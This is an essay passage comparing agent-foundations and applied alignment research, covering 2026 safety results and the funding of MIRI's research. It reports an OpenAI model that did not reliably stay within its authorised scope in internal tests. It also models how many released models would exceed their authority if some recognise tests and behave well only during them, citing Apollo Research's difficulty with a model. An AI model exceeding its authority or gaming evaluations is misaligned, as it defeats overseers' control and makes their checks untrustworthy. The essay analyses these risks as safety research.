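At least one commenter has also changed their mind on the philosophical question, becoming more sceptical of realism about rationality than they already were. They had thought that an AI should learn what people want by looking at people's effects on the real world, but came to take more seriously the idea that human preferences exist only within a model that is itself a useful fiction. On that view, a theory of agency might help people choose a good model, but there would be no true preferences to discover.

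### Applied safety research in 2026

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated researchers had mitigated all ten of the alignment failures it gave them. Applied researchers can reasonably count this as a success. Nobody had to define agency first, and if AI systems can do this kind of work, researchers can get far more of it done. An optimist might also expect each generation of models to help align the next.

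A supporter of agent foundations can accept the results but be less impressed, because Anthropic chose failures it already knew about and could measure. Wentworth worries about systems that do well on a measure while something else goes wrong, and lower scores on ten failures can't rule out others. A harder test would be to hide some kinds of failure from the automated researchers, check whether their methods reduce those too, and then try the same methods on a more capable model.

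The following month, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. One can see this as the safety process working, since OpenAI found the problem and acted on it before the public could use the model. This roughly matches Anthropic's plan of "putting up bumpers". But the current methods OpenAI used to build one of the world's most advanced models hadn't reliably kept it within its limits.

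What the episode implies for other models depends on how many failures the tests miss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of new models would exceed their authority, that the tests catch 90% of these, and that companies release only models that pass. The share of released models with the problem is then

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.1}{0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.7} \approx 4\%$$

If some models recognise the tests and behave well only during them, the tests may catch just half of the bad ones, which would raise the share to about 18%. One caught model is good evidence that the tests catch something, but it doesn't show which of these situations we are in. Apollo Research's difficulty with Claude 4.6 is a reason to worry that some models do recognise the tests.

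Neither event does much to settle the disagreement, because both sides could have predicted it. Pessimists expect applied methods to fix many visible problems in systems that can't yet overpower anyone, and optimists expect some models to fail their tests. Better evidence would come from a question on which the two sides had made different predictions, such as whether a particular method would keep working for a much more capable model.

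### Training, taste and money

Some people attribute the split to the researchers' inclinations and backgrounds. The anonymous critic of Altair's essay thought that mathematics has a "siren-like seduction" for people inclined towards it, because it seems to offer certainty even when a model doesn't fit the problem. The critic suspected that people who aren't professional mathematicians are especially vulnerable. This plausibly explains how someone might go wrong, but the critic offered no evidence about how researchers in this field came to their views.

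There is better evidence that MIRI selected for a certain kind of person. It said in 2018 that it had previously required an extremely close fit with its taste in research, and that many of its staff had arrived with a taste for understanding "the foundations of the universe". Their agreement about what was worth studying is therefore unsurprising, and should count for less than the same agreement among people hired for other reasons. The same would be true of a machine-learning team that hired people for their skill at running experiments. But selection can't explain every case, since Ngo changed his mind without retraining as a mathematician.

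Institutions also affect what people work on. A company that releases models every few months needs methods it can use on the next one. It is harder to know whether employers change researchers' beliefs or attract people who already hold them. Surveying researchers' opinions before and after they change jobs would help.

Funding is the best-documented explanation, though the documents don't all support the same conclusion. Mathematical research on agency is difficult for outsiders to judge, as Open Philanthropy found when it asked experts to review MIRI's papers before Dewey wrote his assessment. In the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, the employee who defended the old programme said that donors who want to buy a specific, known product should give MIRI less, because it tries unusual things and many of them don't work out. A reader then asked which past projects had succeeded, how MIRI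 could tell, and how it had divided its budget among them. The successes the employee named were the agent foundations team and Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book about the danger of superintelligence, but the employee couldn't offer much to help outsiders judge future projects. If most funders want measurable results, applied research has an advantage whether or not it is more useful. The trouble Demski and AFFINE had raising money fits this account.

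MIRI's spending peaked in 2020, when most of its research was secret and donors could evaluate little of it. Open Philanthropy alone gave it $4.38 million that year. At least some funders were willing to pay for work they couldn't assess when they trusted the organisation. The theorists who left in 2024 had published much more of their research, but they no longer had MIRI's reputation or fundraising to support them.
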